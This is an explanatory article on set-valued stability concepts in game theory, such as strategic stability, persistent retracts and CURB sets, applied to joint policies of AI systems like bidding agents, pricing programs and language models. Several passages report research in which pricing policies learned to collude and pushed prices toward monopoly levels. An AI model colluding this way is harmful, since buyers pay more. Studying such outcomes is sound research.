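# Set-valued stability concepts for the joint policies of interacting AI systems

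## Deployed policies, best responses and why one equilibrium can fail to hold

In game theory, a solution concept is a rule that identifies the outcomes one may expect in a game when each player pursues their own payoff. The best known, Nash equilibrium, identifies single lists of strategies, one strategy per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Set-valued stability concepts identify sets of these strategy lists, because a set can be stable even when no single list in it is. Game theorists began proposing such concepts in 1984, and researchers in multi-agent learning have since added others and applied several to AI systems.

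The question of stability arises whenever more than one AI system acts in the same setting. For example, rival sellers' pricing programs react to each other's prices, and bidding agents meet in the same auction. Each system follows a policy, a complete rule that specifies its action in every situation it may face. A joint policy, or profile, lists one policy for each system. Developers and users replace policies that do badly, so it matters which joint policies would remain in use.

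### From deployed policies to a payoff table

*LLM Active Alignment* (2026), which studies populations of language models through Nash equilibrium, describes an agent's action as a policy that maps prompts and past exchanges to probability distributions over text. There are too many such policies to list, so analysts select a few, run them against each other and record the scores. This produces a meta-game in which each strategy is a whole policy and each payoff is an average over many encounters.

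The method is called empirical game-theoretic analysis. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys two decades of it and works through an example in which three bidders compete for three goods sold one after another. A bidding rule could depend on everything the bidder has seen so far, but the example allows only three rules: bid 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 of what the next good would add to the value of the goods already won. Three bidders with three rules make 3³ = 27 profiles, and symmetry leaves ten to simulate. After 10,000 simulations of each, there is one pure equilibrium, in which every bidder bids 0.3 and earns 51.5. A bidder who alone switches to 0.5 earns 44.2, and one who alone switches to 0.7 earns 28.9.

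Other parts of the same table are much less secure. When both rivals bid 0.5, bidding 0.3 earns 36.9 and bidding 0.5 earns 36.8. If that comparison had gone the other way, "everyone bids 0.5" would have been a second equilibrium. If every entry lies within δ of the truth, the estimated gain from a deviation can be wrong by as much as 2δ, enough to create or destroy a tie. Wellman and colleagues also caution that the table covers only the policies somebody included, and that the number of profiles, |S|ⁿ for n players with |S| policies each, soon exceeds any simulation budget.

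Deployed language models can be analysed in the same way. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in every combination on four social dilemmas (games in which each player gains by free-riding on the others). They then treated the scores as payoffs in a game among users who each pick a model to act for them. They ran each combination three times, which they warn may be too few to settle any single match-up, so they rely on aggregates. A model's ranking could depend heavily on the mix of models it faced. In a public goods game with enforceable contracts, the small model Qwen3-30B ranked second when all six models were equally common, but second from last once a simulated population had shifted towards the better scorers.

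A policy in such a game may itself learn. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) build a meta-game for two competing sellers in which each strategy pairs a pretrained pricing policy with a rule for updating it during play.

### Best responses and Nash equilibrium

Write Sᵢ for the set of policies open to player i. A mixed strategy σᵢ gives each policy in Sᵢ a probability. For deployed systems this can mean one program that randomises, or a population of users of whom certain shares run each policy. A pure strategy is a single policy, played with certainty. With σ₋ᵢ for the strategies of all the other players, uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) is player i's expected payoff. The best responses to σ₋ᵢ are the strategies that earn the most against it:

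BRᵢ(σ₋ᵢ) = { σᵢ : uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(τᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) for every mixed strategy τᵢ }

A profile σ is a Nash equilibrium if σᵢ belongs to BRᵢ(σ₋ᵢ) for every player i. It is a strict Nash equilibrium if, for every player, σᵢ is the only member of that set, so that

uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) > uᵢ(τᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) for every τᵢ other than σᵢ.

Away from equilibrium, a player's regret measures how much it gives up: the payoff of a best response minus the payoff it actually gets.

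In reinforcement learning, which trains policies by reward, taking a best response is called greedy policy improvement. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains this correspondence and its main limit, which is that an agent can correctly treat the others as part of its environment while their policies are fixed, but not while all the agents are learning. Nash's condition applies to the fixed case, because it tests each player's policy with the other players' policies held fixed.

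Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, gave an equivalent condition: a profile is an equilibrium exactly when every pure strategy that a player uses with positive probability is itself a best response. So a player who mixes two policies at equilibrium gets the same expected payoff from both. Every strict equilibrium is therefore pure, because a player who mixes has more than one best response.

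### Matching pennies

The problem with those ties is easiest to see in matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails, and the row player wins 1 from the column player if the coins match and loses 1 to the column player if they differ. If the column player shows heads with probability q, the row player's expected payoff is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. The row player's only best response is therefore heads when q is above 1/2 and tails when q is below 1/2, so the row player is willing to mix only at q = 1/2. The same calculation with the signs reversed shows that the column player is willing to mix only when the row player shows heads with probability 1/2. In the game's only equilibrium, both players show heads with probability 1/2.

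At that point the row player expects 0 from heads, tails or any mixture of them, so its payoffs give it no reason to stay at one half. If it drifts to 60 per cent heads, its expected payoff remains 0 until the column player notices, shows tails every time and starts to win 0.2 a round on average. A row player that foresaw this reply would have a reason to return to one half, but the equilibrium condition compares payoffs only against the column player's current strategy.

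A standard defence of mixed equilibria is that nobody has to choose the probabilities. In his doctoral dissertation, Nash interpreted them as average frequencies in a large population. Another interpretation treats them as each player's beliefs about the other. Both make the mixture less strange, but the definition of equilibrium alone does not seem to explain what would keep the probabilities in place. If half the users of a service run one policy and half another, and both policies earn the same, no user has a reason either to switch or to stay. The shares can then drift until something outside the equilibrium condition pushes them back.

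The pricing game of Luo and colleagues contains a mixture of this sort with measured payoffs. In the version where both sellers had a unit cost of 1, ten strategies were played against each other over 10,000 rounds. Four of the ten had an estimated regret of zero against the computed mixed equilibrium, to within a thousandth of a payoff unit. The same game also had a pure equilibrium, in which both sellers start from a policy that learned to collude in training and then adapt quickly. On a scale from 0 per cent (competitive prices) to 100 per cent (full monopoly), play reached about 70 per cent at the pure equilibrium and about 50 per cent at the mixed one. How much buyers lose therefore depends on which equilibrium the sellers reach, and the definition of Nash equilibrium does not determine which.

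The problem remains when a few AI advisers make the decisions. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) analyses a game whose players are language models that advise a population, and proves that the aggregate outcomes of its one-shot equilibria are exactly the mixed Nash equilibria of the game the population plays. For matching pennies, that is again the even mix, where each player is indifferent between the two actions.

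A strict equilibrium does not have this defect, because a player that deviates from it loses payoff. But a game need not have a strict equilibrium. Matching pennies has none, because a strict equilibrium must be pure and the game has no pure equilibrium.

### Why best responses form a set

In matching pennies, the row player's best response switches from tails to heads as q passes one half. When q is exactly one half, heads, tails and every mixture of the two are best responses. A function has only one output for each input, so game theorists use the best-response correspondence, which assigns to each profile σ the set of all profiles in which each player's strategy is a best response to σ. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, said that such a profile "counters" σ, and defined an equilibrium point as a profile that counters itself.

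His proof that every finite game has one depends on letting the answers be sets. It uses a theorem that Shizuo Kakutani published in 1941. Take a closed and bounded convex region, and a correspondence that sends each of its points to a non-empty, convex set of points in the same region. If the graph of the correspondence is closed, some point lies in its own image. The profiles of mixed strategies form such a region, and the remaining conditions hold for these reasons:

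- Some best response always exists, because there are finitely many pure strategies and one of them earns the most.
- A mixture of two best responses is again a best response, which makes the image convex.
- If a sequence of profiles converges to σ, and a sequence of answers countering them converges to τ, then τ counters σ. Expected payoffs vary continuously, so an inequality that holds all along the sequence holds in the limit.

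Suppose a rule replaced each set of best responses with a single strategy by breaking ties in favour of heads. Each player's response would then jump from one pure strategy to the other, and in no profile would each player's strategy be the response to the other's. Allowing every mixture at the tie fills in the jump, so the two response curves cross in the middle. The players' indifference at the tie therefore guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but it also leaves them free to drift away from it.

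Kakutani's theorem gives no practical method for finding the fixed point. *LLM Active Alignment* points out that computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and researchers widely conjecture that PPAD-complete problems have no efficient algorithm.

### Two small games

Matching pennies can sit inside a larger game that has a strict equilibrium elsewhere. In the three-policy game, two systems choose from three policies each (the row player's payoff comes first):

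| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | −1, −1 |
| B | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |
| C | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

If the column player uses a, b and c with probabilities p, q and r, the row player earns 2p − r from A, 2q − r from B and r − p − q from C. If the row player uses A, B and C with probabilities x, y and z, the column player earns 2y − z from a, 2x − z from b and z − x − y from c.

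Suppose the row player uses A without B, so that x is positive and y is zero. Then b beats a, and the column player never plays a. With p = 0, though, A can match B only if q is zero too. That leaves c alone, and the only best response to c is C. So the row player uses A and B together or not at all, and the same reasoning binds a to b. Three equilibria remain:

- Both players mix evenly, the row player over A and B, the column player over a and b. Each earns 1, and a player that switched to C or c would get −1.
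- The row player plays C and the column player c. Each earns 1 and would fall to −1 by any change of policy. This is the game's only strict equilibrium.
- Both players use all three policies. Equal payoffs from A and B require p = q, and equal payoffs from A and C require 2p − r = r − 2p, so r = 2p. The probabilities are (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), for the column player by this calculation and for the row player by its mirror image. Each earns 0.

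The tie game isolates the other difficulty, a player with nothing to choose between:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

The row player gets 1 when the column player plays L and 0 when it plays R, whatever the row player does. All the row player's strategies are therefore best responses to everything, and no equilibrium is strict. If the row player plays T with probability x, the column player earns x from L and 1 − x from R. Every profile with L and x ≥ 1/2 is an equilibrium, and so is every profile with R and x ≤ 1/2. At x = 1/2 the column player is also indifferent, so any mixture of L and R gives an equilibrium. Together, these equilibria form a connected line from (T,L), where both players earn 1, to (B,R), where the row player earns 0 and the column player earns 1.

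Nash gave a more extreme case in 1951, a two-by-two game in which each player's payoff depends only on the other's choice and every pair of mixed strategies is an equilibrium. Such games are exceptional in the sense that almost every finite game has a finite, odd number of equilibria, and a small random change to the payoffs would break up the line of equilibria. But exact ties still arise naturally between policies, because two policies may differ only in situations that never come up, or only in how they affect other players. Luo and colleagues allow for the second kind of tie when they measure how exploitable a pricing policy is. Among the best responses to it, they use the one that gives the original policy its lowest payoff.

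### Three meanings of "stable"

Another of Nash's 1951 examples gives both players 1 if each picks the first of two strategies, and 0 otherwise. Both picking the second is an equilibrium, because neither player can gain by switching alone, but Nash called it "an example of instability". He did not define instability there, and later authors have used "stability" in at least three different senses.

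A joint policy may be stable because no player has a reason to leave it, given what that player believes about the others. In Nash's example, this holds only if each player is certain of the other's choice, because any chance that the other picks the first strategy makes the first strategy better. In the three-policy game, (C,c) remains stable under far more doubt. C is the row player's only best response whenever that player gives c a probability above 3/5, however it divides the rest between a and b. The even mix over A and B is a best response only if the row player believes a and b are exactly equally likely, and even then the player has no reason to keep to the mix. CURB sets extend the test from a single belief to every belief over a group of policies, and they contain all the best responses to all such beliefs.

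"Stable" can also mean that an equilibrium survives small changes to the game, which matters when the payoffs come from simulation. In the tie game, adding a small bonus ε to the row player's payoff for T makes T strictly better than B and leaves (T,L) as the only equilibrium. Adding the bonus to B instead leaves only (B,R), at the other end of the line. The strict equilibrium (C,c) stays where it is under any small change, because each player prefers it to the alternatives by 2 units. Luo and colleagues tested a larger change in an estimated game by lowering both sellers' unit cost from 1 to 0.8. The pure equilibrium moved from the fast-adapting colluders to a slow-adapting policy that had learned to collude much less.

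Stability can also mean that adaptation ends at a point. The equilibrium at (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) survives small changes to the payoffs of the three-policy game, because the indifference conditions still have a solution close by, but adapting players move away from it. If the column player's mix shifts to (0.24, 0.24, 0.52), C earns 0.04 against −0.04 for A and B, so the row player moves towards C, which in turn favours c. If the mix shifts to (0.26, 0.26, 0.48) instead, A and B earn more than C.

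On that side, the players may not settle either. If they take turns replacing their policy with a best response, starting from (A,a), the column player moves to b, the row player to B, the column player to a and the row player back to A. Each player gains 2 from its own move, and the cycle repeats. Convergence can also fail when players don't take turns, since Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that convergence to Nash equilibrium fails for a very broad class of learning dynamics. In this cycle, the players never stop at a single joint policy, but they stay within the four that combine A or B with a or b.

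## Stable sets of Nash equilibria, 1984 to 1991

Game theorists first dealt with fragile equilibria by discarding them one at a time. In 1975 Reinhard Selten ruled out Nash's example of an unstable equilibrium, in which both players pick a strategy that never earns them anything. He assumed that players may tremble, meaning that they play every strategy with at least some tiny probability by mistake. Selten called an equilibrium perfect if each player's strategy remains a best response against some sequence of ever smaller trembles. Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium (1978) also requires that players make worse mistakes with far lower probability than milder ones.

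Both definitions require an equilibrium to survive only one sequence of trembles, and Kalai and Samet (1984), in *Persistent Equilibria in Strategic Games*, showed how weak that requirement can be. In their example, three players each choose low or high. If all choose low, each gets 1. If all choose high, players 1 and 2 get 1 and player 3 gets 0. Every other combination gives everyone 0. Player 3 can earn something only by choosing low, yet the profile in which players 1 and 2 choose high and player 3 chooses low is both perfect and proper. It survives if player 3 slips to high more often than the others slip to low. With slips of 1 per cent for player 3 and 0.1 per cent for the others, player 1 earns about 0.01 from high and 0.001 from low. If the two rates are swapped, low is better for players 1 and 2, and play moves to "all low", where small trembles give nobody a reason to move again.

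The refinements also depended on how the analyst described the game. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, point out that a game's proper equilibria can change when a mixture of existing strategies is added as a separate strategy. In a meta-game, adding a program that flips a coin between two existing policies could therefore change which equilibria are proper, although it lets no player do anything new.

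### Why no single equilibrium meets the requirements

Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, started from the properties a solution should have and let the solution be a set of equilibria. They named backward induction, iterated dominance and invariance as necessary. Hillas and Kohlberg's fuller list comes to this:

- Every finite game has a solution.
- Adding or removing a strategy that merely duplicates a mixture of others makes no difference (invariance).
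- No player uses a weakly dominated strategy, one that never earns more than some alternative and sometimes earns less (admissibility).
- Deleting dominated strategies, one after another, does not overturn the solution (iterated dominance).
- In a game with successive moves, the solution allows for optimal play from every point onwards, including points that play never reaches (backward induction).
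- Players interpret earlier moves as part of a sensible plan where they can (forward induction). If a player turns down a sure 2 to enter a game where one choice pays at most 1 and the other up to 4, the opponent should expect the second choice.

Two pairs of these requirements already conflict if the solution must be a single equilibrium. Kohlberg and Mertens showed the conflict between admissibility and iterated dominance with this game:

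| | e | f |
|---|---|---|
| X | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Y | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Z | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The row player always does best with X, so Y and Z are both dominated. If we delete Z, e weakly dominates f for the column player, so admissibility leaves only (X,e). If we delete Y instead, f weakly dominates e, so only (X,f) is left. A solution must therefore be a set containing both equilibria if it is to include the one left by each deletion.

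Backward induction and invariance conflict in another of their examples. Player 1 can take a sure 1 from player 2 or enter a game of matching pennies for stakes of 2. After entering, player 1 can choose heads, tails or a lottery that pays the sure 1 with probability α and otherwise counts as heads. The lottery only mixes options that player 1 already had, so by invariance the solution should not depend on α. But optimal play after entry requires player 2 to show heads with probability (4 − 3α)/(8 − 4α), which falls from 1/2 towards 1/4 as α rises from 0 to 1. Player 1 takes the sure payment in every case, because entering would earn only α/(2 − α). The value of α therefore changes only what player 2 would do after an entry that never occurs, and an invariant solution that respects backward induction has to include all of these strategies for player 2.

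### Stability under trembles

Kohlberg and Mertens' definition of strategic stability has four steps:

1. Give each player i a tremble probability δᵢ > 0 and a distribution of mistakes ηᵢ that puts some weight on every pure strategy. A player that intends σᵢ then actually plays (1 − δᵢ)σᵢ + δᵢηᵢ.
2. Find the Nash equilibria of this perturbed game, in which the players choose their intentions and take everyone's trembles into account.
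3. A closed set S of equilibria of the original game passes if, for every distance d > 0, there is an ε > 0 such that the perturbed game has an equilibrium within d of S whenever every δᵢ is below ε, whatever the ηᵢ.
4. S is strategically stable if it passes and no smaller closed set inside it does.

The last step is needed because the set of all Nash equilibria always passes the earlier ones. Stability differs from perfection in the third step, which covers every small tremble instead of one convenient sequence of trembles. In Kalai and Samet's three-player game, some trembles leave no equilibrium near the profile with two players high and one low, so that profile fails. In the game with rows X, Y and Z, the column player must choose e if the row player slips to Y more often than to Z, and f if the row player slips more often to Z. Neither (X,e) nor (X,f) passes alone, but the set {(X,e),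 (X,f)} is stable.

Each of the three equilibria of the three-policy game is stable by itself. (C,c) is stable because it is strict. The equilibrium at (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) is stable because the players can compensate for their trembles. Suppose the column player slips 1 per cent of the time, with 80 per cent of its slips going to a and 10 per cent each to b and c. If it intends a, b and c with probabilities of about 0.244, 0.252 and 0.504, its actual play is exactly (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), and the row player remains indifferent. The same sort of correction makes the even mix over A, B, a and b stable, since C still has a much lower payoff than A and B when there is a small chance of c.

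In *Strategic Equilibrium*, van Damme (2002) calls an equilibrium regular if the equations that describe it have a non-singular Jacobian there. Every game with slightly different payoffs then has exactly one equilibrium nearby, which moves continuously as the payoffs change. A tremble has the same effect as a small payoff change in each cell of the table, so every regular equilibrium is stable by itself. John Harsanyi proved in 1973 that almost all payoff tables have only regular equilibria, and for those tables strategic stability excludes no equilibria. It is mainly useful in games with exact ties, which are common when moves are successive because two strategies may differ only at points that play never reaches.

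### Changes to payoffs

The tie game has such a tie. The row player's payoff depends only on the column player's choice, so trembles leave the row player indifferent. If it intends T, it still plays T almost always, and L is the column player's best response. So (T,L) is an equilibrium of every slightly perturbed game, and {(T,L)} is stable. The same holds for every other equilibrium on the line from (T,L) to (B,R). Where T has probability 1/2, the row player can adjust its intended probabilities to keep the actual probability at 1/2.

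Changing the payoffs gives a different answer, since even a tiny bonus for B leaves (B,R) as the only equilibrium. Kohlberg and Mertens' hyperstability uses such changes. A hyperstable set is a minimal closed set of equilibria such that any small payoff change, in the original game or in any version with added strategies that duplicate mixtures of existing ones, leaves an equilibrium near the set.

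In the tie game, the only hyperstable set is the entire line. We can show this by adding a row strategy that plays T with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and giving it a tiny bonus. It becomes the row player's only best response, the column player answers with L, and the only remaining equilibrium has T at 0.7. The same construction singles out every other point with T above or below one half. For the points at exactly one half, we can instead give the row player 0.003 for choosing B against L and 0.001 for choosing T against R. Best responses then cycle, as in matching pennies, and in the only equilibrium T has probability 1/2 and L has probability 1/4. Other small bonuses give L any probability between 0 and 1.

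Each point of the line is therefore stable on its own against trembles, but only the whole line is stable against payoff changes. The row player's payoff runs from 1 to 0 along the line. Which test is appropriate depends on where the tie comes from. If two policies earn their owner exactly the same by construction, and the only doubt is whether the systems will execute them correctly, trembles describe the problem well. If the tie is only an estimate from simulation, the payoff test seems better.

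Hyperstability has its own drawback, which is that its payoff test can violate admissibility. If Z is removed from the game with rows X, Y and Z, then e weakly dominates f. A small bonus for f against X nevertheless makes (X,f) the only equilibrium, so every hyperstable set must contain it. Trembles would exclude (X,f), because any chance of a slip to Y makes e better than f.

Every game has at least one connected set of equilibria that never vanishes entirely when the payoffs change slightly. Van Damme explains that this follows from two results by Kohlberg and Mertens. They proved that the equilibria of a game form finitely many connected pieces, and that the graph of all games paired with their equilibria looks like a rubber sphere stretched around the space of games, with folds but no holes.

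### Mertens' later definition

Kohlberg and Mertens regarded their tremble definition as a first attempt. A stable set could contain no equilibrium that satisfies backward induction, and it could consist of separate points, as {(X,e), (X,f)} does. Hillas and Kohlberg argue that each solution should represent something like a single pattern of behaviour, which requires at least a connected set.

Jean-François Mertens published a stronger definition in two parts, in 1989 and 1991. In the same small game, suppose the row player's slips to Y gradually become rarer than its slips to Z. The column player's equilibrium probability of e stays at 1 until the two rates are equal, can take any value then, and is 0 afterwards. The graph of this probability is a connected curve with a vertical step. The 1986 definition needs only the two ends of the step, because one or the other is an equilibrium for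 every tremble. Mertens required a connected piece of the graph that covers all small trembles and cannot be continuously deformed to leave any of them uncovered. He stated this condition using homology, the branch of topology that detects holes. The solution then includes the vertical step and becomes the full set of profiles in which the row player plays X.

These sets meet the requirements listed above and two more about who is in the game. If separate groups of players play unrelated games, the stable sets of the combined game are the products of the separate games' stable sets. If outsiders' choices do not affect a group's payoffs, the group's solution is the same with or without the outsiders. In both running examples, the single-point solutions remain stable because each of those equilibria either stays fixed or moves continuously as the trembles vary.

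In *On the Definition of the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, Hillas (1990) perturbed the best-response correspondence instead of the payoffs or strategies, and met all of Kohlberg and Mertens' requirements. *On the Relation Among Some Definitions of Strategic Stability* (2001) showed that his condition is weaker than those in Mertens' definitions.

### Persistent retracts

None of these definitions removes the equilibrium at (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) in the three-policy game, which adapting players move away from. A simpler definition in Kalai and Samet's 1984 paper does remove it. They define a retract as a product R = R₁ × … × Rₙ, where each Rᵢ is a non-empty, closed and convex set of player i's mixed strategies. A retract absorbs a profile σ if every Rᵢ contains at least one best response to σ. If R absorbs all its own profiles, it is a Nash retract, and the minimal Nash retracts are exactly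 the single Nash equilibria.

For a stronger condition, they also require R to absorb every profile within some small distance of it. A retract that meets this condition is called absorbing, and an absorbing retract that contains no smaller absorbing retract is called persistent. A persistent equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium inside a persistent retract. Every finite game has a persistent equilibrium, and every persistent retract contains at least one proper equilibrium.

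Under Kohlberg and Mertens's strategic stability, the players may move to a new equilibrium near the old one, so they can adjust a mixed equilibrium to offset trembles. Kalai and Samet instead keep the retract fixed and look for best responses inside it. If the column player in the three-policy game moves slightly from (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) towards c, only C is a best response, so the single point contains no best response and is not absorbing.

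Another of their results applies here because no policy in this game is dominated and no two policies earn their owner the same against everything. Under this result, each player's part of a persistent retract consists of all mixtures over some subset of its policies. The profile (C,c) is a persistent retract by itself, since each policy is the only best response to anything near the other. A persistent retract that contains A must also contain b, B and a, each being the best response to the one before. The block of all mixtures over A and B, together with all mixtures over a and b, absorbs its neighbourhood, because A or B earns more than C whenever c has probability below 1/2, however the column player divides the rest between a and b. By symmetry, the column player has a best response in the block whenever C has probability below 1/2.

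There are no other persistent retracts, because any retract that contains C must contain c as well, and so contains (C,c). Two of the three equilibria, (C,c) and the even mix, are therefore persistent. The block also includes profiles that are not equilibria, such as (A,a), and the alternating best responses of the previous section cycle through these profiles.

Persistence is much less selective in the tie game. Kalai and Samet treat two strategies as equivalent if they always give the player using them the same payoff, whatever the others play, even if they affect the others differently. T and B are therefore equivalent for the row player, and a retract has to include only one representative. Any mixture that plays T with probability above 1/2, paired with L, is a persistent retract, as is any mixture that plays T with probability below 1/2, paired with R. At exactly 1/2, the retract must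 include all mixtures of L and R. Every equilibrium on the line is therefore persistent, so persistence, like the tremble test, does not resolve the tie.

According to *Invariance properties of persistent equilibria and related solution concepts* (2002), neither persistent equilibria nor persistent retracts guarantee both invariance to equivalent strategies and the avoidance of weakly dominated ones, although slightly rewording the definition of retracts achieves both. *On Sustainable Equilibria* (2020) recounts that Myerson considered persistence when he looked for a definition of equilibria that could last as social norms, but rejected it because it fails invariance. He ended with a conjecture about the index of an equilibrium, which is +1 or −1 for regular equilibria. The indices of all equilibria in a regular game add up to +1. In the three-policy game, (C,c) and the even mix each have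 index +1, so the equilibrium at (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) has index −1. The index therefore divides these equilibria in the same way as persistence.

### Objections and replies

A practical objection is that these sets are hard to compute. Checking stability directly requires considering every direction in which players might slip. The standard Lemke–Howson algorithm for two-player games follows a path of strategy pairs until it reaches an equilibrium, but it is not guaranteed to find more than one. Regular equilibria are easier to handle because, once the equilibrium is known, its stability can be checked by computing a determinant. When no player has equivalent strategies, there are also only finitely many candidates for persistent retracts. The three-policy game has 7 × 7 = 49, but a game in which two players have ten policies each has more than a million.

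It is also unclear what recommending a set means. Hillas and Kohlberg call their own understanding of this "very incomplete and sketchy", but they give an example in which a set makes good sense. Player 1 can end the game with 3 for each player, or continue. If it continues, player 2 can give player 1 a payoff of 4, or let player 1 choose between 0 and 2. Player 1 should stop as long as the probability of getting 4 is at most 1/2, and the stable set contains all those possibilities. Player 1 does not need a more exact forecast. The argument is weaker when there is a third player whose best choice depends on which point of the set the others are at. It also gives little support to the hyperstable line in the tie game, where the row player's own payoff varies along the line.

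Another difficulty is what players infer from an unexpected move. Hillas and Kohlberg report a 1988 result by Drew Fudenberg, David Kreps and David Levine that any Nash equilibrium can be self-enforcing if such a move can be a sign that the game is not as described. Hillas and Kohlberg would write all such uncertainty into the game before analysing it. This is consistent, but hard to do for deployed systems whose users' aims are only partly known.

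None of the definitions explains how players would arrive at a stable set. Hillas and Kohlberg accept this limit because they ask only which outcomes fit the players' individual incentives, not which strategies players will actually choose. The limit is serious for agents that keep learning. The equilibrium at (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) passes every version of the tremble and payoff tests, but a small deviation is enough to start the players moving away from it.

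Players who begin inside a stable set may have no positive reason to remain there. At the even mix in the three-policy game, A alone is as good a response as the mixture, but it lies outside the stable set. Harsanyi gave a partial answer in 1973. He supposed that each player has tiny private variations in its payoffs, so that it almost always strictly prefers one policy. The mixture then describes the opponent's uncertainty about which policy that is, and nobody has to randomise. Harsanyi showed that this works for every regular equilibrium, provided that the variations are independent across players and smoothly distributed. The result does not cover the tie game, where no equilibrium is regular. In 1991, Kaushik Basu and Jörgen Weibull instead required a set to contain all the best responses to it. *Strict Incentives and Strategic Uncertainty* (Carlsson and Wichardt, 2019) quotes Basu and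 Weibull's description of this approach as "dual" to that of Kohlberg and Mertens, who select sets contained in their own best responses.

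## Sets of strategies closed under best responses, 1984 to 1991

Basu and Weibull's requirement grew out of the more basic question of what a rational player could choose without knowing what the others will do. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, answered it independently in the same issue of *Econometrica*. Bernheim argued that rationality alone does not lead players to a Nash equilibrium, because a player can only do its best given its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs can be reasonable but wrong.

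Beliefs still have limits if the players know that they are all rational. The row player should not expect the column player to use a strategy that is a best response to no belief at all. Nor should it expect a strategy that the column player could justify only by expecting something irrational from the row player, and so on. A strategy is rationalizable if it survives every level of this reasoning. In a finite game, we can find the rationalizable strategies by deletion:

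1. For each player, delete every strategy that is not a best response to any belief about the others' strategies.
2. Do the same in the smaller game, where beliefs cover only the strategies that remain.
3. Stop when a round deletes nothing.

Duggan and Le Breton (2014) show in *Choice-theoretic Solutions for Strategic Form Games* that the order of deletion does not affect the result. With two players, each round deletes exactly the strictly dominated strategies, those that earn less than some other pure or mixed strategy whatever the opponent does. With three or more players, more strategies can survive if players may believe that the others' choices are correlated, because each player then has more possible beliefs. Bernheim did not allow such beliefs, because the players choose separately.

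In the three-policy game, the procedure deletes no policies. Each of the four policies in the cycle is a best response to another policy in the cycle, and C and c are best responses to each other. All nine joint policies are therefore possible, including (A,c), where both players get −1. In that case, the row player chose A because it expected a, and the column player chose c because it expected C. Each player's reasoning about the other was consistent, but both expected the wrong policy.

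Such a wide set can be reasonable. Bernheim gives a game with a single equilibrium, in which each player gets a payoff of 3. Two other strategies for each player are rationalizable because they form a cycle of best responses like the one through A, b, B and a. If the players keep to those strategies and outguess each other equally often, each gets an average payoff of 3.5. But Bernheim called multiplicity a severe problem for prediction. He proved that, in a large class of games with continuous strategies, a continuum of strategies is rationalizable unless there is only one Nash equilibrium and repeated best responses always lead to it.

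### The closure condition

Deletion starts from the whole game and removes what nobody could justify. It does not test whether a smaller group of policies could sustain itself if the players expected each other to stay within it. For this test, let X = X₁ × … × Xₙ be a product of non-empty sets of pure strategies, one set for each player. Let βᵢ(X₋ᵢ) contain every pure strategy of player i that is a best response to at least one belief over the others' strategies in X, and let β(X) be the product of these sets. Basu and Weibull (1991), in *Strategy subsets closed under rational behavior*, call X closed under rational behaviour, or CURB, if

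β(X) ⊆ X.

If a set of strategies X is CURB, a player who is certain that the others will stay inside X has no best response outside it. A CURB set is minimal if it contains no smaller CURB set.

Every policy in a minimal CURB set is a best response to some belief over the set. This is because restricting the beliefs never adds best responses, so if X is CURB, β(X) is CURB too, and a minimal X must equal β(X). Basu and Weibull call a set with β(X) = X tight. The rationalizable strategies form the largest tight set, and the minimal CURB sets are the smallest ones.

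Every finite game has at least one minimal CURB set. The whole game is always CURB, since there are no strategies outside it. If it contains a smaller CURB set, we can move to that set and repeat the search, which must end because there are finitely many sets. Basu and Weibull also proved that minimal CURB sets exist in games with infinitely many strategies if the strategy sets are compact and payoffs vary continuously.

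A player may have no best response when payoffs are discontinuous. If the cheaper of two sellers gets every buyer, a seller wants to undercut its rival by as little as possible, but no amount is the smallest. *Equilibrium Cycle* (2024) extends minimal CURB sets to discontinuous games like this one. It replaces closure under best responses with stability against moves out of the set, and adds a requirement of instability against moves within it.

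Two different minimal CURB sets cannot overlap. Benisch, Davis and Sandholm (2010) prove this for two players in *Algorithms for Closed Under Rational Behavior (CURB) Sets*. If two CURB sets overlap, any belief over their intersection is also a belief over each set, so all the best responses to it lie in both, and the intersection is also CURB. If both sets are minimal, they must therefore be the same. In a two-player game, this holds even if we know only that the sets share a row, because the column player's best responses to that row then lie in both sets. With more players, two different minimal CURB sets can share one player's policy, for instance if that player has only one, but they cannot share a joint policy.

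Each CURB set X also contains the support of a Nash equilibrium (the policies that the players use with positive probability). By Nash's theorem, the game restricted to the policies in X has an equilibrium. In it, no player can earn more by switching to another policy in X. Switching to a policy outside X can't earn more either, because X contains all the best responses to the other players' policies. The profile is therefore also an equilibrium of the full game.

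### Strict equilibria and formations

A single joint policy is a CURB set exactly when it is a strict equilibrium. Minimal CURB sets therefore extend the idea of strict equilibrium to games that have no strict equilibrium. In the auction simulated by Wellman and colleagues, "everyone bids 0.3" is a CURB set by itself, because both alternatives earned clearly less.

Like strict equilibria, CURB sets also survive small changes to the payoffs. Against any belief over a CURB set, the best policy inside earns strictly more than every policy outside, and in a finite game this margin has a positive minimum. If every entry in the payoff table is off by less than half that minimum, the set is still CURB under the true payoffs. It may no longer be minimal, though, because correcting the payoffs can break a tie and leave a smaller CURB set inside it.

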